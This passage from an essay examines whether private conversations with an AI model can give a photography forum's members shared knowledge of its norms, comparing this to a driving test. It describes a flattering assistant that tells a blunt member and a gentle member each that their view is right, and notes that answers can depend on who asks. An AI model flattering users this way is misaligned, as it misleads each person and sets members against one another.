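### What people infer from a private chat

Private answers could create common knowledge under conditions like those of a driving test. Drivers study alone, but each can rely on the others to know what a red light means because everyone knows that the test is compulsory and the rules are the same for all. An assistant could have this effect on the photography forum if nearly all members asked it about harsh replies, it gave them all the same answer, and they knew that both were true.

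None of these conditions is safe to assume. Even ChatGPT reaches fewer than half of American adults, and many of its users will never ask about a forum's manners. Timoneda's results show that answers on contested subjects can depend on who is asking. Anyone can look up the rules of the road, but a member can't see other people's chats to check whether they got the same answer.

Members may assume that everyone gets the same answer even if they don't. If people regard a flattering assistant as unbiased, they have little reason to suspect that it would tell someone else the opposite. A blunt member who asks whether honest criticism is fair and a gentle member who asks whether insulting beginners is rude could both get a yes. Each might conclude that any sensible member who asked would be told the same thing. When the next harsh reply appears, the gentle member objects, and both members expect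 the forum to agree with them.
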